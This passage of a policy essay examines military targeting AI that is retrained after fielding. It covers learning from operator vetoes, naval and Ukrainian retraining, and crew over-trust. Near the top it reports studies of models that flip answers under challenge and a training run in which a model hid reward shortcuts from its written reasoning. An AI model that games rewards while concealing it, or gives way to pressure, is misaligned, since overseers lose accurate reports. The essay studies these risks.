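A system that learns from people's objections can also become too quick to give way. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11 per cent of their answers, though the question contains no information about the right answer. Its authors suggest that training on human ratings has taught models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but they could not look inside the models to confirm this. A drone with the same tendency might stop nominating real tanks after a few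 mistaken vetoes. That would not endanger civilians, but the army might not notice the change.

### Training that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026 Google reported on a training run that applied directly to this reasoning. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended, and how often the reasoning mentioned them.

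According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in the first run.

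An overseer who counted only admitted shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving, and an army might draw the same conclusion about its system from a falling number of vetoes. The parallel is limited because this was one small run that was not part of any production model, and because a target recogniser does not write out reasoning from which it could omit a shortcut. But the run does show that a model can admit to fewer shortcuts while taking more of them.

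### Does a recogniser need goals?

Sceptics can object that a target recogniser has no goals, and that talk of it misleading operators or avoiding vetoes makes it sound like a scheming opponent. This is a fair objection to some of the theory. A recogniser that only scores images does not choose a next action, so the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa does not apply to it. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it also does not decide whether to wait for a person.

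The trailer example, however, does not depend on the system having goals. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because the log contains ten trailers labelled as approved targets, and any method that fits the log well will reproduce that error. Goals, or something like them, matter more for a drone that also learns where to fly or when to send a nomination. Such a drone could learn to send its doubtful nominations when operators are busiest, because approvals are more frequent then.

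### Leaving vetoes out of the training data

A more practical objection is that engineers can stop using vetoes for training, but deleting the vetoed nominations and keeping the approved ones makes the problem worse. Of the 80 vehicles that look like guns, operators approved 60 guns and 10 trailers and vetoed the other 10 trailers. Deleting those 10 leaves only approved vehicles, so the score that best fits the data rises from 0.875 to 1. Orseau and Armstrong similarly warn that in reinforcement learning, removing interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias.

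Engineers could instead ignore all the operators' decisions and retrain only on images whose content somebody has established independently. This is a much better answer, and the results for models trained on true correctness support it. The veto would still stop individual strikes but would no longer affect the next version. Retraining this way would take more time and leave less data, because analysts would have to trace vehicles that drove away, perhaps with later images from other sensors, and would often fail. They would also need to include some approved targets and some vehicles that the drone never nominated, or the sample would have the same gaps as the log.

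Vetoes can still influence the system after engineers remove them from the training data. Suppose the engineers train two versions on verified images and test both with operators. The first behaves like the "before" column in the table, and operators approve 91 per cent of its nominations. The second behaves like the "after" column, and operators approve 95.8 per cent. If the engineers release the version that operators approve more often, they will choose the one that leads to 18 wrong strikes instead of 10.

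Even a frozen model can adapt to vetoes stored in its memory, so the army would have to control what that memory holds as well as what engineers use for retraining.

### From language models to weapons

The hardest objection to answer is that none of these experiments involved a weapon. A language model can invent a quotation or construct a persuasive argument, whereas the drone only draws a box around a vehicle. Much of the effect in the reading task came from better arguments, so there is good reason to expect a smaller effect from a plain recogniser. The programming task is closer to the drone's case, because evaluators relied on a few familiar checks and the trained model's mistakes passed them. Operators who check for a gun barrel or tracks could have the same trouble. The reading task would also be much more comparable if an army added a language model to write a justification for each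 nomination.

The training also differs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards, including errors the judge misses. A recogniser retrained each week on a fixed log cannot explore in this way, so it might take many rounds to produce the same result, or never do so. But the language-model experiments ended after one course of training, while an army might retrain on its operators' decisions for years.

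No result described here shows how fast a drone's catch rate would fall, and for some systems it might not fall at all. This depends mainly on whether operators' mistakes follow a pattern. An army could find out by having experts check a sample of past approvals and vetoes without time pressure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. Engineers might adapt it to measure whether training on approvals favours mistakes that operators overlook. The method was developed for reinforcement learning, so it would suit a drone that learns from rewards better than one that learns only from labelled images.

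## Whether fielded weapons learn after approval

The argument about vetoes matters in practice mainly if armed forces keep changing models after they approve a weapon, and some do. The US Navy and Ukrainian drone makers retrain target-recognition models between missions, and the Navy can do it within days. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a fielded weapon that changes its own parameters during a mission. There is even less evidence of weapons that adapt through stored memory, although language models, which can adapt this way, are now part of software that the US military uses to find targets.

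Many weapons keep the same model for long periods. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which covers the war in Ukraine up to about May 2025, describes drones that carry out pre-trained tasks and cannot adapt unless people fine-tune them. But both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, and a recognition model that never changes gets easier to fool.

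### Project AMMO

The best-documented case of retraining between missions is Project AMMO, which updates the models that underwater drones use to detect mines. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. DIU's director, Doug Beck, described the old process for one such drone, the Lionfish (Taylor, 2024). Operators pulled the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later, so the model was in effect frozen in the meantime.

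At an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy showed that it could cut the time for a model update by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Domino Data Lab, a software supplier on the project, reports in *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and deploying the new model to the drones fell from 6 months to 6 days. The drop in deployment time is also 97 per cent, so the official figure may describe deployment alone.

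At one update every six days, the Navy could field about 60 versions a year instead of two. Public accounts do not give the number it has actually fielded, and a demonstration at an exercise is not routine use. The Navy's spending suggests that it wants routine use. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award to expand the project, and Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* described a further $99.7 million contract in 2026, meant for clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. That is a supplier's forecast, but the drones do need retraining for new waters, because both the seabed and the mines differ from one sea to another.

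Mine-hunting is a fairly low-risk use of a learning recogniser. An underwater drone that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes time, whereas the drone in the example may destroy a tractor. However, gCaptain reported that the Navy was exploring how to use the technology to identify enemy ships and planes.

The 2026 contract also offers the closest public parallel to learning from vetoes. According to Tom's Hardware, the software will monitor the detection models in the field so that operators can spot failures and push corrections while the system is operating. If corrections start from failures that somebody noticed, they miss the ones nobody noticed, as a log of vetoes does. A navy can find some of these by surveying the same stretch of seabed again with another sensor.

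### Combat footage in Ukraine

Ukrainian firms use small datasets to train small models that run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that engineers frequently retrain target recognisers on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. The report is based on dozens of interviews and describes the situation around the end of 2024. It does not give a typical retraining interval for drones.

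It does give one for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then upgrades every station remotely. Zvook is a sensor, not a weapon, but each upgrade affects a network that covers about 20,000 square kilometres. Many Ukrainian radars stay off until Zvook raises an alert, so an upgrade that made it worse at detecting one kind of missile could leave radars off when that missile came.

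Installing an update takes much less time than gathering the data. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* reports that new software for the TFL-1, a guidance module for small attack drones, takes minutes to install. The installation time does not show how often the maker retrains the module's model.

Ritters (2026) reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that Ukraine opened a portal in March 2026 giving allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of drone footage. The portal adds over five terabytes a day. Avengers AI Labs, the defence ministry's training platform, holds more than five million annotated frames. The ministry releases the data after a delay to protect soldiers still in the field, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

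Who labels those frames matters for the argument about vetoes. CSIS describes volunteers and private teams who annotated the footage under written standards. The Avengers team also checks models on images kept out of the training data, including tanks under nets and hidden in bushes. This process is much better than training on an operator's approvals, because the footage includes vehicles that no model flagged and an annotator has more time than an operator in combat. The annotators may still mistake a good decoy for a tank. Drone makers can also train on data from their own battlefield operations, and outsiders don't know how they choose the labels for it.

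Most of these drones still leave the choice of target to a person. Usually the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, using what the Kyiv Independent called fairly simple machine vision. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built about two million drones in total. That proportion has probably changed since then. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots stated in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that autonomous weapons were being deployed in Ukraine, but did not address whether they learn. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

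### How often Maven changes

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses computer vision to detect objects in satellite and drone imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over that part of the work in January 2023. A few months later, an NGA director said the agency had used scenarios from the war in Ukraine to improve Maven's algorithms, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023). So Maven's models change after they enter service, but there is no public figure for how often.

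The NGA validates companies' computer-vision models in a 90-day process (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*), which may indicate how often fielded models change. If every retrained version had to pass through this process in turn, Maven could receive about four versions of each model a year. It is just as possible that the agency accredits a model once and lets its maker update it afterwards, which would allow changes every week. The difference matters because more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

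### Learning during a mission

According to the CSIS report, Ukrainian forces had deployed only basic object recognition and tracking. The same section describes systems that learn from each operation and use reinforcement learning to refine their responses, which could give the impression that drones already learn in flight. But learning "from each operation" could also mean that engineers retrain the model afterwards.

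Few such weapons are likely, at least among cheap drones, for practical reasons. Training a model takes more computing power than running it, and small chips have little to spare. During flight, nobody is there to check which of the drone's predictions were right. A one-way attack drone also destroys whatever it has learned when it hits the target, unless it sends the new parameters home first, and jamming often prevents that. These limits are weaker for a large aircraft or ship that carries powerful computers and comes back.

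Secrecy weakens this conclusion more for some weapons than for others. Dozens of Ukrainian firms compete for orders and advertise their drones' features, so a firm whose drone learned in flight would probably advertise that too. A classified American, Chinese or Israeli programme might leave no public trace. Captured weapons would not settle the question either, because an analyst would need the parameters from before and after a flight, and Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to prevent that kind of examination. In the United States, the public may be getting less information than before. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes experts who urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of material its predecessor had supplied.

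Learning during a mission therefore seems to be a future problem for mass-produced drones, and whether secret programmes already use it is an open question. That makes the UN clause on mission parameters more of a precaution than a response to a known weapon.

### Memory, trackers and swarms

Adaptation without retraining is harder to rule out, because ordinary software does it. After a pilot locks a drone onto a truck, the tracking program has to follow the truck as it turns or drives into shadow. Many trackers store a small picture of the target and update it as new frames arrive. If something blocks the view, the tracker may start updating the picture from the wrong object. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. Public accounts do not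 establish the cause, but a corrupted picture of the target could produce that behaviour even in a frozen model.

This kind of memory lasts for seconds and concerns one target that a person chose. Swarm software has to store more information. Lawfare describes Styx, software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in which each drone plans its own actions while anticipating those of the others. Each drone's behaviour therefore depends partly on what its neighbours have just done, so a trial with three drones may not reliably predict how thirty would behave. That is a reason to test whole swarms, but it is not evidence that Styx retains data from one mission to the next.

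### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

By spring 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their language models on classified networks, where they search large volumes of data for patterns. Some of these models run inside Maven. Nothing public indicates that they choose targets alone or fly armed drones, or that the models in Maven keep a record of which suggestions an operator accepted. But language models usually work through a long task using a record of what has happened so far, and a targeting assistant's record could include the operator's past approvals.

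The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about how far to trust such models. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified systems, and the company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the weapons also needed proper oversight. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models by September, and the move in Maven had finished months earlier.

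Anthropic's limit, like the categories in the American directive, was based on autonomy. It would have allowed a language model to propose targets to an operator. A person would still have been part of the decision, but the limit would not have protected the operator's ability to judge well whether to veto a target.

The move to other vendors is also an example of change after approval, and it went further than retraining. The Pentagon replaced one model with others from different companies in a system that people were using for operations. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither remark is about errors. The department may have measured the new models' mistakes and retrained users to expect them, but it has not said so publicly. Michael wants several vendors because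 the leading model changes "every month" or even every week, so more replacements seem likely.

### Do the rules need a separate category for AI weapons?

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that governments wrote their rules for an older kind of weapon. The paper comes from Harvard neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan's group, with a co-author at the US Army War College. Older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy follow fixed rules and behave predictably. Weapons built on machine learning are harder to interpret, behave differently when their inputs change, and may perform worse over time. The paper argues that existing frameworks do not distinguish between the two kinds and so have no measures suited to the newer one.

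Its remedy is a category called AI-LAWS, defined by two criteria. The system must be unable to function without machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or drifting after deployment, and that learning must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. The Harpy does not meet the first criterion. The drone in the example meets both, even when an operator approves every strike, as would a model on a headquarters server that only recommends targets. The proposal's main attraction is that it would cover these last two kinds of system, which can escape the directive's senior review.

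The diagnosis is right about the directive's definitions, which sort weapons by who selects the target and would put the Harpy and a neural-network drone in the same class. But it is too sweeping for the rules as a whole. NATO's principles apply specifically to AI, and the UN draft of December 2025, which came after the paper, explicitly mentions real-time machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that the directive calls for review after model updates. They make a stronger and more precise complaint that it does not define a "substantial" update or specify how often a retrained model should be re-evaluated.

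The paper offers less evidence than its tone suggests. It describes the risks as "already visible in deployed systems" and lists 26 military systems, from attack drones to command software, but it documents no case in which learning made one of them worse. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. For this example, it cites a general article on AI errors and a study of how drivers understand a self-driving car faced with an altered stop sign.

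The criteria also leave out the distinction that matters most for learning, which is whether a system keeps changing after approval. A recogniser left unchanged for five years and one retrained every week both count as AI-LAWS, though only the second can acquire new errors from retraining. The paper does identify one way this could happen: engineers who keep tuning a model for one place may fit it too closely to the conditions they test in, so that it does worse in other places where nobody has checked it. A useful rule would need both the paper's category, to decide which weapons to examine, and a separate trigger for re-examining them with each update.

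### Records that would settle the matter

Most of the uncertainty exists because records are missing, not because they are hard to make. Engineers who retrain models usually keep some of these records already.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Date each model version entered service | How often does the weapon change, and how many versions followed the approved one? |
| A code computed from the parameters before and after each mission | Did the model change in flight? |
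| Sources of the labels used in training | Did operators' approvals and vetoes shape the next version? |
| What the memory held at each nomination | Could earlier decisions have influenced a frozen model? |
| Replacements of a vendor's model | Did the system change without any retraining? |

Governments have a fair reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that a drone received a new model every six weeks could estimate how long a new kind of decoy might keep working. A defence ministry could give update intervals to a parliamentary committee or an auditor, or publish them a year late. No armed force appears to have published even whether it trains models on operators' approvals and vetoes. Disclosing that would be much less risky than disclosing update intervals, because a yes or no would give an enemy little help.

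## Whether operators can judge a system that keeps changing

An army with complete records would know which version of a model was running on any given day, but an operator looking at a nomination needs to know which kinds of mistake that version tends to make. Crews learn this from training and experience, and an update can make what they have learned wrong even if the new model is more accurate. Only a few experiments provide direct evidence of this. Much more research examines people who trust automation too much, but most of it concerns systems that stay the same.

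### How a better model can make a worse team

Suppose the drone makes 50 wrong nominations in a month. It mistakes a farm trailer for a towed gun 40 times and a civilian fuel truck for a military tanker 10 times. The crew know that it confuses trailers with guns, so they check every reported gun closely and catch 90 per cent of those mistakes. They have come to trust the drone on tankers and catch only 40 per cent of the mistakes with trucks. They miss four trailers and six trucks.

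Engineers then retrain the model, and wrong nominations fall from 50 to 30, of which 10 are trailers and 20 are trucks. But if the crew check as they did before, they miss one trailer and 12 trucks, so wrong strikes rise from 10 to 13 and the catch rate drops from 80 to 57 per cent. Unlike the harm from training on operators' approvals, this can happen even if every label in the training data is correct. It may also be easier to fix, because the crew will miss only three mistakes if they learn to check tankers as carefully as guns.

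In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested the effect with paid online workers. The workers labelled box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. The true labels were random, so workers could only learn where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square, and could not get better at the task itself. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

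After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results. The incompatible one left workers worse off than if Marvin had never improved, at least until they had learned the new pattern of errors.

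The payments show how large the loss could be. The table is for a worker who knew the system's old errors perfectly, in the extreme case where an incompatible update moves every error to objects on which the worker trusts the system.

| Per 100 objects | Marvin's errors | Advice the worker accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 80 right | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 15 | 80 right | $3.20 |
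| Incompatible update, old habits | 15 | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 |
| Either update, new errors learned | 15 | 85 right | $3.40 |

A worker who keeps the old habits also wastes effort checking 20 objects that Marvin now gets right. A drone crew could similarly veto strikes on real guns because the previous version of the system often confused them with trailers.

### Updates that keep old behaviour

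Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as

*C* = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, so a score of 1 means that the update has broken nothing. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger dataset made every model more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new version of a model of hospital deaths was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. A weekly update to a drone would normally add far less data, so it should break less, but the result shows that ordinary training does not protect against new errors.

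The proposed remedy is to change what training penalises:

total penalty = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for mistakes, *D* is an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much the extra penalty counts. In the tests, engineers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant a considerably larger loss. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an account of the same research, suggests that when the loss is too great, developers should instead explain to users how the model has changed.

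There seems to be little later work on this idea. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried fitting each update to a particular user, on the grounds that people rely on a system for different things. In one test the gains ranged from about 4 to 60 per cent, but the "users" were categories in a dataset, such as husbands and unmarried people, rather than people working with a model. Personalized updates would also be a poor fit for weapons, because testers would have to examine a separate version for each operator.

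Compatible training is more promising for a whole fleet, provided engineers compare each new model with the version the crews trained on. If each weekly update kept 98 per cent of the previous version's correct answers and never recovered the rest, only 78 per cent of the original correct answers would remain after 12 updates. The method also has a moral drawback that did not arise in the experiments. A commander might reasonably prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes about ambulances, even if it makes a few unfamiliar mistakes about tractors.

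### Over-trust in systems that stay the same

The best-known military example of over-trust is the Patriot, a US air-defence system. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes both shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

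The Army had deployed its batteries expecting heavy missile attacks, which leave people little time to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", according to MIT Technology Review. In the end, the batteries shot down eight Iraqi missiles, possibly nine. The general in charge of air-defence artillery was worried enough about "unwarranted trust in automation" to ask the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

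The crews' training suited a different battle from the one they faced, though no learning model was involved. A weapon that learns could create the same mismatch even in the battle its crew had trained for, because its behavior would have changed since the training.

Experiments give a more mixed picture of over-trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, that was attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most.

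This pattern suggests that a little knowledge can make people too trusting. But changing an answer to follow the advice was not always a sign of too much trust, because the advice was sometimes right.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public an 18.2 per cent chance.

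The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of the trials analysed. Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. In their account, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding the ship's combat system, which had identified the aircraft correctly.

Another of their results bears more directly on updates. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. Members of the public changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' distinction as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is generally sensible to trust a tested system more. But in the experiment, the description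 was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who applies the same reasoning after hearing that the drone's model passed extensive testing could trust the June version too much if the tests were of the January version.

Steady improvement may add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Retraining aims to make a system consistently accurate. The cadet study did not test this effect, because the cadets never worked with a system that changed, nor did it test whether people notice a target that the system fails to flag.

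### The case that crews will adapt

The most direct reply is that operators learn too. After the update, the results of Marvin's workers recovered and stabilized before the game ended. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) similarly found that when people worked repeatedly with an AI teammate, performance fell after the first round but had risen again by the fourth. Some participants could modify the AI themselves, which improved results when its workings were easy to interpret. These participants had an advantage over the drone's crew because they knew when they had changed the system.

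At 40 nominations a day, the crew would see as many cases in two days as Marvin's workers saw after the update. That might be quick enough for weekly retraining if the crew learned the result of every decision, as the workers did in the game. But the crew may never find out that a "tanker" was a fuel truck. Without that feedback, even two months of experience may teach them little about the new errors.

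Retraining can also remove the mistakes that people are worst at catching. Suppose the update had removed all 10 mistakes about fuel trucks and left the 40 about trailers. The crew would still catch 90 per cent of the trailer mistakes, so wrong strikes would fall from 10 to four without any new training for the crew. Tired operators who struggle to distinguish trucks at night would gain most from such an update. An army that froze its model to keep the crew's knowledge of it accurate would give up that improvement.

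Delaying a software fix can be dangerous too. During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot computers tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computers for so long.

Armed forces also update software all the time, and crews usually carry on working. But a crew can operate a new version smoothly and still miss its errors, so this is limited evidence that crews can judge a changing system. New equipment has confused experienced crews before. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that the Navy first blamed the crew, but that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation "without considering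 the effect to operators who are trained and proficient" on older equipment. The ship's software did not learn, but unlike the Patriot shootings, the case involves a change in equipment.

Crews can probably adapt to most updates if someone tells them what has changed and they can see their mistakes. It is much less safe to assume that they will adapt just by using the weapon.

### What the rules require after an update

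The American directive and the UN draft of December 2025 both call for operators to understand the weapon. The directive is more demanding about training and interfaces, but only the UN draft mentions automation bias, or relying too much on automation.

| Subject | US directive (2023) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Services certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, and review the training "periodically" | States should train personnel to understand capabilities and limitations in the expected circumstances of use |
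| Interfaces | Must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show what the system will do and what they must do | States should provide "understandable" interfaces |
| Over-trust | No specific clause | States should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" |
| After a modification | New tests, and a new senior review for some weapons | New legal review if the impact is significant |
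| New operator training after a modification | No express requirement | No express requirement |

Neither text therefore explicitly requires new operator training when a model changes, though both leave room to argue for it. The periodic reviews that the Department of Defense requires could support such training, since an operator who expects the wrong errors does not understand what the weapon can and cannot do. But an annual review would count as periodic, even for a drone that changes every week. If a modified weapon needs a new senior review, officials must check before fielding that adequate training is available and that crews use it, but this requirement does not cover the drone because it is semi-autonomous.

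The directive also calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel", a clause that Scharre (2023) identifies as new in the current version. The clause could help crews if they count as relevant personnel, but an army might equally decide that it refers only to engineers.

The training clause in the GGE on LAWS draft applies before deployment and, "as applicable", throughout the weapon's life, which on a generous reading covers every update. But the draft's wording on automation bias became less useful. Under the May 2025 version, according to Kahn and colleagues, states were to "detect, correct or mitigate" such bias. By December the wording was "prevent and mitigate". This is weaker because a state could claim to have prevented over-trust by lecturing operators about it, without the measurement that detection requires.

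A rule could require a short briefing, with pictures of the new mistakes, whenever tests showed that errors had moved to a kind of vehicle the crew trusted the system to identify. This would be more realistic than making crews repeat the whole training course every Monday, which would be unworkable. Engineers could also release updates monthly, or use compatible training to reduce how much crews have to relearn.

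*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) offers a way to check whether a briefing has worked. In its experiment, one group read a document describing an AI agent before playing a surveillance game, while another practised with the agent. Participants then predicted the agent's behaviour, such as whether it would choose a distant cluster of targets over a single one nearby. After each update, a drone crew could answer similar questions in a few minutes. A good score would show that the crew knew about the fuel trucks, but they might still miss one under pressure.

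### The same crews before and after an update

An army could directly measure how an update affects operators' judgement, but no armed force appears to have published such a trial for a learning weapon. Crews would first review recorded target nominations from the version they know, including some that testers know to be wrong. After the update, the same crews would review the new version's nominations for similar scenes, at the same pace and with the same quality of video. Testers would compare both the share of wrong nominations caught and the number missed, because the share caught can fall even when fewer mistakes get through. They would also count wrongly vetoed targets, since a crew could catch every mistake by vetoing everything.

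Some crews should keep the old version throughout the trial, to show how much of any change in performance comes from practice or boredom. Only half of the crews that receive the update should get a briefing on its new errors. The trial also needs newcomers who have trained only on the new version. If they catch 90 per cent of its wrong nominations and the unbriefed veterans catch 57 per cent, the veterans' old knowledge is probably the problem, and a briefing may solve it. If the newcomers also catch only 57 per cent, the new mistakes are probably just hard to see, and the army would need better video, more time for each decision or a different model.

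## Which test and evaluation provisions would cover a learning weapon

A trial in which the same crews use two versions of a weapon needs someone with the duty and the staff to run it. The Pentagon's testing rules come closer to creating that duty than its directive on autonomous weapons does, because they require testers to track a system's performance after updates. But the main testing manual excludes some kinds of AI, and less than six months after it took effect, the defense secretary ordered deep cuts to the office that issued it.

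### A manual that expects models to change

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing (trials under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It defines AI-enabled systems to include any hardware or software that uses AI even in part. The manual therefore covers the drone in the example, even when an operator approves every target, and would also cover a scoring model on a headquarters server. Both can fall outside the directive's requirement for senior review.

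The manual treats retraining as a normal part of a system's life. Test plans must set out when, how and how often engineers train the models, and which regression tests follow. Programme managers must write criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. Testers must help evaluate changes in effectiveness, including those from "intentional model updates or model drift". They must also characterise unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its inputs. This wording is broad enough to cover learning during a mission.

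However, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types" until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the drone's target recogniser, but not a drone that learns from rewards where to search, or a language model that proposes targets. Most of the experimental evidence on training with human approval comes from the types of AI that the manual excludes.

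The manual also has no clause on stored memory. Each programme writes its own triggers for testing, and the manual sets no minimum frequency, so a programme could plan one test a year for a model that changes every week. The test office could object if the programme was on its oversight list.

Two non-binding guidebooks advise testers who work earlier, during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recognises that systems can keep learning in operation, and calls for regression tests of their worst performance as well as their average. Testing the worst performance matters because a machine-learning model's errors do not grow smoothly as conditions get harder. A new version of the drone's model could match the old one's average performance and still fail badly on, for example, ambulances in low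 sun.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) devotes a chapter to learning in the field, which it calls "dynamic learning" and describes as not yet widespread. Test results show only how such a system behaved when it was tested. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but it could affect the vehicle on any brown terrain. New experience can also replace nearly all of a system's original training, and training on rare situations is especially at risk. For example, a drone that encounters only trucks all summer might lose its ability to recognize an ambulance.

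But according to the same chapter, burdensome or outdated tests could delay useful learning, and an enemy may find it easier to exploit a system that never changes. Any new provision therefore must not be so burdensome that armies can no longer update their weapons.

### Fewer people to check more versions

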